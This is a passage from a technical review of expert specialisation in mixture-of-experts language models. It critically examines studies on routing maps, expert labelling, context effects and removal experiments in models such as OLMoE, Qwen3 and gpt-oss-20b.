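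Their specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an expert's mix of tokens and the average mix in its layer, minus the value expected by chance. They measured the mix over clusters of vocabulary instead of domains. They formed between 10 and 5,000 clusters using the model's output matrix, which converts the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence lies between 0 and 1. It would be about .96 for an expert whose tokens all came from one cluster, if that cluster made up 1% of the layer's average mix.

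Herbst and colleagues calculate the score once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens its output promotes. To find the promoted tokens, they apply the model's output matrix directly to the expert's output vector. This method is unreliable in early layers, where outputs are still far from a prediction of the next word, so they use it mainly in the middle and late layers.

They also had a language model write a short label for each expert. It saw 20 snippets of text in which the expert had an especially large effect, along with the tokens the expert promoted. A second language model then used the label to tell 10 more such snippets from 10 that belonged to other experts. These are the results for three OLMoE experts:

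| Expert | Subject of the label | Input score, 10 and 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 and 5,000 clusters | F1 of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | .01, .07 | .05, .35 | 1.00 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Rules of role-playing games | .03, .10 | .11, .42 | .82 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | .11, .18 | .03, .13 | .88 |

The LaTeX and games experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promote an unusual mix. The games expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into" in texts about games, and promotes words such as "raid" and "Damage". A routing map with one row per word would make this expert look like a generalist. A map of text domains might identify it, but only if games had their own row. The names expert shows the opposite pattern, receiving distinctive fragments of names and promoting a wide variety of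 fragments.

Output scores in OLMoE's late layers are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But merging clusters cannot increase the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so finer clusters tend to give higher scores for any expert, including a broad specialist.

The low scores with 10 clusters are more informative, since an expert with a broad domain should already stand out there. But the clusters don't necessarily represent subjects. One consists of word stems, such as "analys" and "synth", so even a biology expert might score low.

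Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above .8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded .9. With equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, always answering yes would give an F1 of .67.

They then tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to match their labels, such as "the elephant in the room" for an expert that should promote "room" after "the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select the expert 80% of the time, but an OLMoE expert with an even load would be idle for 87.5% of tokens anyway, so this isn't evidence of selectivity. The matched sentences show that experts often do what their labels describe, but they can't reveal a second,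 unrelated function.

### Where the papers disagree

Both papers reject the idea of one expert for medicine and another for law. They disagree about whether an expert has one coherent narrow task or several unrelated ones, partly because they choose examples differently.

Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each expert's label on the 40 snippets in which that expert had the largest effect. Lasy and colleagues wrote labels with the same method, but tested each one on 15 passages in which the router selected the expert and 85 in which it didn't, without choosing passages for a large effect. Their scoring model also used a stricter standard for matching the label. Always answering yes would score .26 on this test.

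| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most common tokens | .30 | .34 |
| Snippets with the largest effect (Herbst and colleagues' method) | .38 | .31 |
| 45 features per expert (Lasy and colleagues' method) | .49 | .60 |

In OLMoE, 19% of the labels written with Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero. An expert's largest effects may therefore come from one coherent task, while the router sends it most of its tokens for other reasons. The feature-based descriptions cover more of those reasons, but with an F1 of .49 they still miss many selections or predict false ones.

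The methods may also influence how many tasks each paper finds. Herbst and colleagues asked for one hypothesis of 3 to 12 words, which leaves little room for unrelated tasks. Lasy and colleagues gave their language model examples already grouped by feature and told it to merge similar groups, but the grouping still makes a list of separate topics more likely.

The question can be hard to settle, as expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE shows. It was labelled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets. The label scored only .46, since the expert also completes words such as "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. Herbst and colleagues count this as a labelling failure. One could describe its completions as several unrelated topics, or as the single task of continuing after a very short fragment.

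Herbst and colleagues also found that individual neurons inside experts respond to single concepts more often than neurons in ordinary models. They take this as a reason to expect whole experts to be coherent. But as Lasy and colleagues point out, an expert can represent each feature cleanly even if its features are unrelated. It could have one neuron for bruises and another for resistors.

*SAE Interprets MoE*, published in November 2026, provides evidence for both views. It applies an autoencoder to the combined output of an expert layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since this output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, the researchers can calculate how much each expert contributes to each feature. They describe an expert by the features for which it supplies at least 20% of the activation on average.

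In layer 30, most experts' features centre on a few themes. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features are about Java programming, compared with 1.9% for the other experts. For another, 78.1% are about geometry. But expert 72 combines algorithms with exercise and health, the kind of unrelated mixture that Lasy and colleagues describe. The paper gives percentages for only four experts, too few to show how coherent a typical expert is.

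The results may also differ because the models do. Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b and uses half the proportion of them for each token. Each expert can therefore cover a narrower range of text, which could explain why *SAE Interprets MoE* finds more coherent experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and why Herbst and colleagues' labels worked best on it.

If single experts do mix unrelated topics, combinations of experts may be easier to interpret. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b that had the same highest-scoring expert in every layer from 8 to 16. Tokens in the same group often had related meanings, even across languages. For example, "overseas" was grouped with two Chinese words for the same idea. A token's expert in one layer may leave several topics possible, and its experts in the following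 layers may narrow them down.

A more direct test would be to learn a separate set of features for each expert's output and check whether each set has a common theme. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained such autoencoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. With 512 features per expert, the autoencoders explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 39% when the sets were shuffled among experts. Bistras and Johnson have not yet labelled the features, so we don't know whether each expert's set has one theme or several.

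## How the map changes with context, layer and generated text

A model's routing map can change a lot while its weights stay the same. The same word can go to different experts in different sentences, and a question can go to different experts than its answer. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (April 2026), Xi Wang, Soufiane Hayou and Eric Nalisnick trace these differences to the hidden states, the router's input. They argue that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, and that this arrangement often doesn't match human categories.

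### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The router multiplies a token's hidden state x by the matrix W to get the experts' scores. For two tokens with hidden states x and x′, the distance between their scores is:

‖Wx − Wx′‖ = ‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the hidden states, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If ‖W‖ is 2 and the hidden states are 0.1 apart, the scores are at most 0.2 apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter limit, which depends mainly on how far W stretches vectors along the directions in which hidden states vary most. When they checked both limits on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in scores were far below both.

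The inequality sets a maximum but no minimum for the difference between two tokens' scores, so tokens with very different hidden states can get the same scores. In gpt-oss-20b, W turns 2,880 numbers into 32 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 2,848 independent directions without changing any score. The team compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts, at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states.

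The paper's abstract nonetheless calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The token pairs show that they aren't necessary. They are sufficient for similar scores, but only roughly for the same selection, because top-k routing has a sharp cut-off. If the experts on either side of it score 1.01 and 1.00, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. In one test, the team removed all but the 1,200 main directions from hidden states with 2,048. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. (Some of these changes may only be swaps in rank between two selected experts.)

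The formula also doesn't show that specialisation comes from the hidden states rather than the router. W determines which differences between hidden states affect the scores, so a different W would give a different map of the same hidden states. Training adjusts W and the experts together, and *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) reports that the two become geometrically linked.

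### Directions that all tokens share

The hidden states in a batch of text often have a large component in common. Suppose this component adds 3 to expert A's score and nothing to the others. A would then run on almost every token, which the balancing loss discourages. Training can fix the imbalance by changing W until the shared component adds the same amount to every expert's score. Softmax and top-k routing depend only on the differences between scores, so the shared component no longer affects the choice of experts. The router then selects them by what distinguishes the tokens from each other.

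Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for a simplified balancing loss, assuming the scores are small. They suggest the result could explain why micro-batch balancing gave Qiu and colleagues such flat maps. In a batch of purely legal text, the shared component includes whatever marks the text as legal, so the loss pushes the router to ignore that component. Wang and colleagues didn't train any models to test this explanation.

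They looked for the effect in released models. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores don't, because W responds only weakly to the shared direction. They found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base or Moonlight, which balance the load without a loss term. But the developers of those two models also used a different optimiser, Muon, so the balancing method may not be the cause of the difference. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, by the same three authors, argues that hidden states that are too alike unbalance even an untrained router.

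Shared directions might also explain the standing committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues found on exam questions, because these questions have similar syntax whatever their subject.

### The same word in different contexts

A token's hidden state initially represents only the token, then takes in context from layer to layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context, and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b routed it to. The two contexts shared most experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. They say this conflicts with the context-independent specialisation that Xue and colleagues reported in OpenMoE. They attribute the difference to OpenMoE's limited training but don't test that explanation.

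Examples from one word and one sentence are only illustrations. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested six models on about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. They asked each model to define the word in context and recorded which experts it used. In all six models, the experts used for the two sentences overlapped more when the word had the same sense, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The difference was small, though, at a few hundredths on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to surround it with similar words, so the router may be responding to those rather than to the sense itself.

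Olson and colleagues also replaced one word in a sentence and kept the rest fixed. Changing "glorious" to "splendid" should preserve the meaning better than changing it to "notable". Across many such examples, replacements with the same meaning kept more of the original experts.

The token still matters at every depth. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* compares hundreds of versions of a C sorting function written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts. The table covers matched positions in programs that compile differently. Each value is the number of experts that both tokens use, divided by the number that at least one uses.

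| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .709 | .101 |
| 8 | .495 | .190 |
| 14 | .485 | .223 |
| 20 | .437 | .194 |
| 38 | .401 | .118 |

Chance would give .016. Two occurrences of the same token share about 6.6 of their 8 experts in layer 0 and about 4.6 in layer 38. Different tokens share the most experts in the middle layers, about three. Xue and colleagues' claim is roughly right for the first layer of this model, but not for later ones. All the programs answer the same prompt, so occurrences of the same token might share fewer experts across unrelated documents.

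Routing can identify which problem a model is working on. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) examines the routing in a Qwen model at the step where it produces the marker that ends its turn. Across ten maths problems, the routing for one problem was closest to that for a different problem less than 5% of the time. The model always produced the same token at this step, so the differences in routing must have come from the preceding text.

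### Sixty solvers, thirty questions

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether two solutions to the same problem use much the same experts. They used solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 questions from a February 2025 maths competition. Expert numbers from different models can't be compared, so they looked at how a single mixture-of-experts model routes both texts, and averaged the results over three such models.

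For each solution, the team listed the busiest experts until the list covered 80% of selections, then measured the overlap between lists as in the table above. The lists for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as those for one model's solutions to different questions. In every layer, the overlap between different models was well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same question.

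An overlap of 60% can mean that two lists share three quarters of their experts. For example, two lists of 20 experts with 15 in common contain 25 different experts in total, so their overlap is 15/25, or 60%. But chance overlap could also be large. If each list covered half of a layer's experts, random lists would overlap by about a third.

All the solutions are competition maths, so the experiment shows how much routing varies within a subject, but not whether maths and law use different experts. It also lacks a comparison between different models' solutions to different questions, which would show how much the question affects routing once the writer has changed.

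The solutions may differ in vocabulary, layout, length and how much of the text is planning, calculation or checking. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (*Routes of Reasoning*, 2026) labelled these activities sentence by sentence in text generated by Qwen3-30B-A3B. A simple classifier predicted the label from the router's scores for one token with an average F1 of .61, compared with .10 for always choosing the most common label. Over whole segments, router scores gave better predictions than word counts (.71 against .57), so the classifier wasn't just picking up phrases such as "let me check".

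The experts associated with an activity tended to be the same across mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. For planning, checking and concluding, six of the ten most strongly linked experts were the same in all six datasets. A model that spends half its solution checking would therefore use different experts from one that checks once, even if both used the same method. This could explain some of the gap between solvers, though nobody has tested it on the 60 models' solutions.

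### Prompts and answers

A language model processes a token it has generated the same way it would process that token in a prompt, so differences in routing between prompts and answers come from the text and its context. A researcher can map the routing of an answer by feeding the prompt and the saved answer back into the model.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of prompts that matched in one respect and differed in another:

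- two concepts to explain in the same style
- one concept to explain in plain or mathematical language
- competition maths problems to solve in different languages

Routing was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. Once the model began generating its answers, routing stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others. The team concludes that the routing of a prompt does not reliably predict the routing of the answer.

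The conclusion is sound for closely matched prompts, but a person could predict some of the divergence by reading them. Two prompts can differ by only a few words, one of which names the language of the answer. The answers are then in different languages, which models tend to route differently in their first and last layers. Counting the experts used on the prompts wouldn't reveal this.

For more varied requests, the prompt is a much better guide to which experts the answer will use. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a system that assigns requests to servers so that requests processed together use similar experts. They tested three models on two sets of requests, one covering code, maths, medicine and law, and the other covering many languages. For 1,000 requests in each of the six combinations of model and request set, they correlated how often each expert ran on the prompt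 with how often it ran on the answer. The average correlation was .69, and the six averages ranged from .56 to .79. Pairing prompts with answers to other requests gave a correlation of only .18, so the match isn't just due to experts that run often on all requests.

The two results are compatible. A prompt's routing can be enough to tell a legal request from a medical one, but not to predict how the answers to two nearly identical prompts will differ. Answer length may also matter, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick followed some answers over thousands of tokens, while Choi and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens in their serving tests.

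### Late layers in gpt-oss-20b

Unrelated prompts can also use almost the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. While the model processed the two texts, routing in the later layers was nearly identical. As it generated its answer to the exam question, the routing diverged from that of the Wimbledon passage, first in the later layers.

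The team thinks this happens because gpt-oss-20b starts its replies in much the same way, with a fixed marker for its reasoning and then a phrase such as "We need to". If the late layers already represent the coming reply, their hidden states will be similar even for very different prompts. This explanation fits the last token of a prompt best, because only that position directly produces the first token of the reply. It is less clear why the hundreds of tokens before it are also routed alike.

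Two comparisons support a link between the convergence and the reply format. The convergence was weaker without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. ERNIE-4.5, which had instruction training but doesn't write out its reasoning first, didn't show comparable convergence. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b still differs between languages, so those layers don't lose all contrast.

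To test whether the unused experts mattered, the team ran gpt-oss-20b on one handwritten paragraph and kept only the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each of the last few layers. Pruning the last two layers this way removed 40 of the model's 768 experts and raised the loss on prompts about four topics by less than 10%. The loss rose much more when the test text included answers, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them, so experts that looked redundant on prompts were important for answers.

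A rise of nearly 10% in loss is not negligible. If the loss were 3 nats per token, it would increase perplexity by about a third. Percentages could also exaggerate the contrast between prompts and answers, because models usually have a lower loss on their own answers than on a user's text. A rise of 0.2 would be 7% of a loss of 3 but 40% of a loss of 0.5. But the routing also diverged during the answer, so the use of percentages is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

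The importance of late-layer experts for generation varies with the model and the rule for choosing which experts to remove. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) blocked the half of the experts with the smallest weights in each of the last five layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model then translated 500 programs into another language, and 419 of the translations were the same as or similar to those it produced before the experts were blocked.

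### What to report with a map

Researchers should state which layer a map shows and how they chose it. Choi and colleagues drew heatmaps of generated text with a row for each subject or language. For each model, they used the layer that best separated the rows, so a typical layer would look less divided.

Context length can also affect a map. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick repeated each input up to 12 times, the models routed unrelated texts more similarly. This happened even in models whose late-layer routing had not converged when each text appeared only once. Repetition strengthened the direction that the hidden states shared. The experiment changed length and repetition together, so the effect of length alone is uncertain. Cutting all the texts to the same length would still remove one possible cause of differences between rows.

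For a chat model, researchers should also say whether they used the chat template and whether they counted its tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the count keeps identical markers from making the rows look alike, but the markers still influence later tokens through attention.

Text the model reads and text it writes need separate maps. Sharma and colleagues drew three for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, covering the prompts, the reasoning and the final answers in 878 code-translation tasks. Some experts were used more during reasoning, others more during the final answer, and many were used in both. More experts were inactive in the answers, but this could be because the answers had fewer tokens. Comparing equal-sized samples would settle that.

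### Maps of whole datasets

These results weaken claims about individual questions more than they weaken maps of whole datasets. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found the usual contrast between datasets when they compared 100 sequences of web text with 100 of maths text. For each of the 19,900 pairs of sequences, they measured how similar the average hidden states were and how similarly the two sequences used the experts. The two measures were strongly correlated in the middle layer of all five models. Pairs from different datasets had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same dataset, which explains why web text and maths would have different rows in a heatmap.

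Averaging over many sequences removes much of the variation that makes single solutions hard to interpret. If a maths row combines text from hundreds of writers, one writer's habits have little effect on it. But averaging can't remove the effect of something the whole dataset shares, such as every maths sequence being a worked solution.

Domain structure also persists in generated text. Choi and colleagues counted how many different experts a server needed at each step to continue a batch of answers. Batches from one subject needed 17–21% fewer than mixed batches of the same size. Batches in one language needed only 3–10% fewer, perhaps because people ask about many subjects in each language.

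Grouping requests by the routing of their prompts reduced the median time per generated token by an average of 1.4–4.6% compared with grouping them by known subject, and 2.9–7.9% compared with grouping them by known language. Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between requests in the same language, which a heatmap with one row per language averages out. Part of the gain may come from spreading the work more evenly over the servers.

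## Whether the marked experts do the domain's work

An expert that receives most of a model's maths tokens may still contribute little to the model's maths. The expert adds pᵢEᵢ(x) to the layer's output, where pᵢ is its routing weight and Eᵢ(x) is its output, and either factor can be small. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.30 and an output of length 1, while expert B has a weight of 0.05 and an output of length 10. Each counts as one selection on a routing map, but A contributes a vector of length 0.3 and B one of length 0.5. Even a large contribution may be unimportant if another expert would have supplied nearly the same vector.

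### Busy experts that hardly matter

Developers who want to shrink a model need to know which experts they can delete. *REAP the Experts* (2025) compares two rules: keep the experts selected most often, or keep those with the highest average of routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. When half the experts of Kimi-K2, a large open model, were deleted, none of the reported benchmark scores was above .18 under the frequency rule, while scores under the other rule ranged from .43 to .92. But in Llama-4-Scout, which has only 16 experts per layer, the two rules did almost equally well.

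Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ban&Pick*, took the experts used most on maths in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and removed them one at a time while the model read 1,000 maths questions. Most removals barely changed the model's predictions, but three changed them clearly. Removing expert 18 in layer 9 had the largest effect, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.16.

The team then took 24 problems the model had answered wrongly from another maths set. Forcing the router to include expert 18 produced 5 correct answers, while forcing it to include the experts that had little effect on predictions gained little or nothing. The numbers are small, and almost any change to a model can flip some answers. Chen and colleagues also don't report the same test on other subjects, so expert 18 may be just as important for law.

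*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares routing statistics with the effects of removing experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. No routing statistic averaged over a body of text predicted how removing an expert would affect individual tokens. The expert's routing weight on the token itself predicted the effect only in OLMoE's last layer, and only weakly (effect size of 0.23 standard deviations).

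### When another expert can take over

In January 2024, *DeepSeekMoE* tested how replaceable experts are by masking the experts with the highest routing probabilities for each token and letting the router choose from the rest. The paper compared a model that selects 7 of 63 small routed experts with one that selects 2 of 16 larger ones. Both had a loss of 1.808 on the Pile before masking, but the loss rose faster in the model with small experts, so its experts were harder to replace. The paper didn't split the results by domain, so an expert that was hard to replace could be a generalist.

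They also disabled the model's shared expert, which wouldn't appear on a routing map, and activated one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which raises perplexity from about 6.1 to 11.2.

The models in *DEMix Layers* (2021) have one expert per labelled domain, and training sends each domain's text to its own expert. Deactivating the legal expert raised perplexity on legal text from 8.9 to 20.9, nearly as high as the 22.7 of a model retrained without legal text. These experts were specialised by design, but finding the same pattern in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would be much stronger evidence of a specialist than a dark cell in its routing heatmap.

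A lack of damage after removing an expert is weaker evidence that it doesn't do the domain's work than damage is that it does. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a test that removed a single expert linked to a concept, such as religion or clock time, and compared the result with removing a matched expert. Across 64 new prompts per concept, removing the concept's own expert made no reliable difference. The model may compensate for one missing expert. For clock time, it also had almost no room to get worse, because it already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%.

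### Different neurons in the same expert

One expert can serve several domains with different parts of itself. Each expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons. For token t, neuron i has an activation aᵢ(t), which depends on the hidden state, and adds aᵢ(t)wᵢ to the expert's output. The vector wᵢ is fixed after training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026) scores each neuron by the size of what it adds over a whole domain:

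importance = ‖wᵢ‖ · √(Σ [p(t) aᵢ(t)]²), summed over the domain's tokens

Here p(t) is the expert's routing weight, or zero if the token doesn't select the expert. Suppose ‖wᵢ‖ is 0.5 and the expert runs on two tokens. The first has a routing weight of 0.3 and an activation of 2, and the second has a routing weight of 0.1 and an activation of 8. The products are 0.6 and 0.8, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 1. Multiplying by ‖wᵢ‖ gives the neuron an importance of 0.5. The score corrects for small routing weights and small outputs, but it doesn't account for other neurons that could replace this one or cancel its output.

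The researchers scored every neuron in OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models on nine groups of text. Chat, maths, medicine and Chinese each had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of "generation" text, such as worked solutions or web pages. Code had only generation text. Each group contained 128 documents, half for choosing the important neurons and half for checking them. When the researchers counted the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer as important, the important neurons from the two halves of a group overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model. Those from different groups overlapped by 15–24%, compared with 6.25% expected by chance.

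The halves came from the same datasets, so some of the agreement may reflect a dataset's style. Routing also contributes, because an expert that receives more maths tokens has more chances to build up high scores on maths. But different groups had only 15–24% of their important neurons in common, well below the 29–49% expected if routing were the only cause. In that case, an expert's neurons would rank in the same order for every domain, so an expert with 100 important neurons for maths and 60 for medicine would have all 60 among the 100.

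Experts must therefore use partly different neurons for different domains. Expert B in the four-expert example could have one set of neurons that responds strongly to maths tokens and another that responds to Chinese. Its column on the heatmap would still be even, and its dot still in the centre of the triangle.

Vocabulary explains some, but not most, of the difference between domains. The researchers repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 vocabulary items that appeared in every group, and the gap between same-group and different-group overlap kept 74–91% of its size. The same word or punctuation mark evidently activates different neurons in different kinds of text.

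### Where a domain's neurons are

To connect neurons with routing, the researchers took the neurons that were important for exactly one group. These exclusive neurons made up 28–40% of a group's important neurons. For each expert and domain, they then calculated:

enrichment = domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons / domain's share of all exclusive neurons in the layer

This ratio has the same form as routing preference but uses neurons instead of tokens. An expert counts as enriched if its ratio is above 1 by more than chance would explain. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and they held 66–83% of the domain's exclusive neurons.

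Enriched experts also tended to receive more of the domain's text. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference on held-out documents ranged from .37 in Qwen1.5-MoE to .67 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Qwen3, a domain's enriched experts received 40% of that domain's selections and 14% of other domains', compared with 27% and 23% in Qwen1.5-MoE.

Part of this correlation is built into the importance score, which adds up contributions over the tokens an expert receives. Dividing by the number of tokens reduced the correlations to the .16–.38 mentioned earlier. A routing map is therefore a rough guide to where a domain's neurons are, and a better one in some models than in others.

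Experts can also keep changing after the routing map settles early in training. The rank correlation of neuron importance between OLMoE's first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.34, and neurons inside experts continued to change rank in importance even when routing barely changed.

### Exam questions and ordinary text

A text's format, as well as its subject, affects which neurons matter. The first two rows of the table are the researchers' averages over six models and four thresholds for importance. The last row averages their figures for different subjects in the same way.

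| Texts compared | Both multiple-choice | One of each | Both generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new documents | 67% | – | 61% |
| Same subject, different format | – | 35% | – |
| Different subjects | 21% | – | 15% |

Maths texts in different formats share about half as many neurons as maths texts in the same format. Changing the subject instead of the format reduces the overlap more. The comparison between formats somewhat exaggerates the effect of format alone, because the two formats use different datasets and the maths multiple-choice group includes science questions.

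A map made from exam questions may therefore miss much of how a model processes ordinary prose on the same subject. This is a particular concern for the standing committees, which Wang, Xu and colleagues identified mainly using multiple-choice questions.

### Removing a domain's neurons

The researchers then set each group's top 10% of neurons to zero and tested the model on matching tasks. As a control, they removed a random 10%. These are the scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

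| Test | Source of the removed neurons | Before | Domain's top 10% removed | Random 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 96.3 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Maths, generation | 96.7 | 0.9 | 95.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | Medicine, multiple-choice | 76.4 | 38.4 | 76.4 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | Chinese, multiple-choice | 83.6 | 40.0 | 83.2 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | Chinese, generation | 83.6 | 76.4 | 83.2 |

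Across models, removing the top-scoring neurons hurt performance more than removing random ones in 94 of 96 comparisons, so the scores do identify neurons that matter for performance. Format also mattered, as neurons chosen on Chinese exam questions were much more important for C-Eval than neurons chosen on Chinese prose.

But the team tested the model only on tasks from the same domain as the removed neurons. At this threshold, most of a domain's top neurons probably rank highly for some other domain too. Removing the maths neurons might have damaged the model's English or its ability to write an answer at all. Removing random neurons is also a weak comparison, since most neurons contribute little to any given text. Removing the top medical neurons and testing the model on maths would show how much of the damage is specific to the maths neurons.

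The two exceptions to the pattern show why a single benchmark can mislead. Qwen1.5-MoE's score on PubMedQA rose from 14.6% to 46.4% after its neurons for medical multiple-choice questions were removed. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, while the damaged model mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%.

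### What a convincing test needs

To show that an expert does a domain's work, a removal experiment should meet three conditions:

- **Separate samples:** Researchers choose the experts on one sample and test them on another. Otherwise, an expert that matters for a few particular questions can look like a specialist.
- **Equally busy controls:** They also remove other experts that run on about as many of the domain's tokens, with similar weights. A randomly chosen expert may be nearly idle on that text, so removing it would do little harm whatever it had learned.
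- **Other domains:** They measure the damage outside the domain, for both the suspected specialist and the controls.

Suppose removing a suspected maths expert raises the loss by 0.30 on maths and 0.28 on law, while removing another expert that is used equally often raises it by 0.15 on each. The first expert is more important in both domains, but barely more specialised in maths. If removing it raised the loss on law by only 0.05, there would be good reason to call it a maths specialist.

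The earlier shuffling of routers in models trained with Expert Divergence Learning doesn't meet the third condition, because it shows that experts differ but not which domain each one serves.

### Six groups of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) came closer to this standard than most. They studied Cohere's Command A+, which selects 8 of 128 routed experts per layer for each token. Before removing any experts, they used routing to choose 16 for each of six domains and recorded their predictions. They counted a group as a module only if removing it damaged its own domain more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any related domain.

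| Experts removed | Rise in loss, own domain | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise in a related domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Only the Arabic group passed once the team allowed for sampling error. When the model ran without that group's experts, its perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia articles rose from 8.2 to 49. On the raw figures, Spanish and maths also passed, Spanish by only 0.002, and code narrowly failed.

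The effect of removing experts also differed between loss and test scores. Removing the maths experts hardly affected the loss on general questions, but it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a maths test and 11 on a general one. The maths test had only 25 questions, so the 16-point drop was four answers. Removing the code experts raised the loss on code but didn't change the score on 60 programming problems.

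These results may understate how specialised individual experts are. Salomone and colleagues appear to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, which would mix specialists from some layers with unrelated experts from others. The control group had the same number of experts but was not matched for how often they were used, which makes the first half of the test too easy to pass.

The same study masked up to 32 of the experts that all the domains used most. Accuracy on general questions fell gradually, by about 11 percentage points in total, so heavy use in every domain doesn't make an expert in this model irreplaceable.

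### Domain experts and driver experts

Another approach is to identify influential experts directly and compare them with the experts marked on the map. *What Gets Activated* defines a domain expert as one that the router selects often and with high certainty in a domain, and a driver expert as one whose router score strongly affects the model's predictions. An expert can be both. To find drivers, the researchers change an expert's score slightly and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after.

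They then weakened each group by multiplying its router scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.8. The table gives accuracy on school maths problems.

| | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Domain experts weakened | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Driver experts weakened | 75.2% | 75.8% | 75.0% |

Weakening the drivers did two to eight times as much damage as weakening the domain experts. This fits the idea that being selected often is different from being influential, but the drivers were chosen for their influence, so a larger effect was to be expected. On MMLU, neither change lowered the score by more than about 2 points. The researchers don't report weakening random experts or ones selected equally often, or testing the maths drivers on another subject, so the drivers may be important for every subject.

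Strengthening the domain experts gave the same maths accuracy, to two decimal places, as strengthening the driver experts in all three models (82.09%, 86.76% and 81.62%). The two groups can't consist of the same experts, because weakening them had different effects, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

### Steering a model towards its experts

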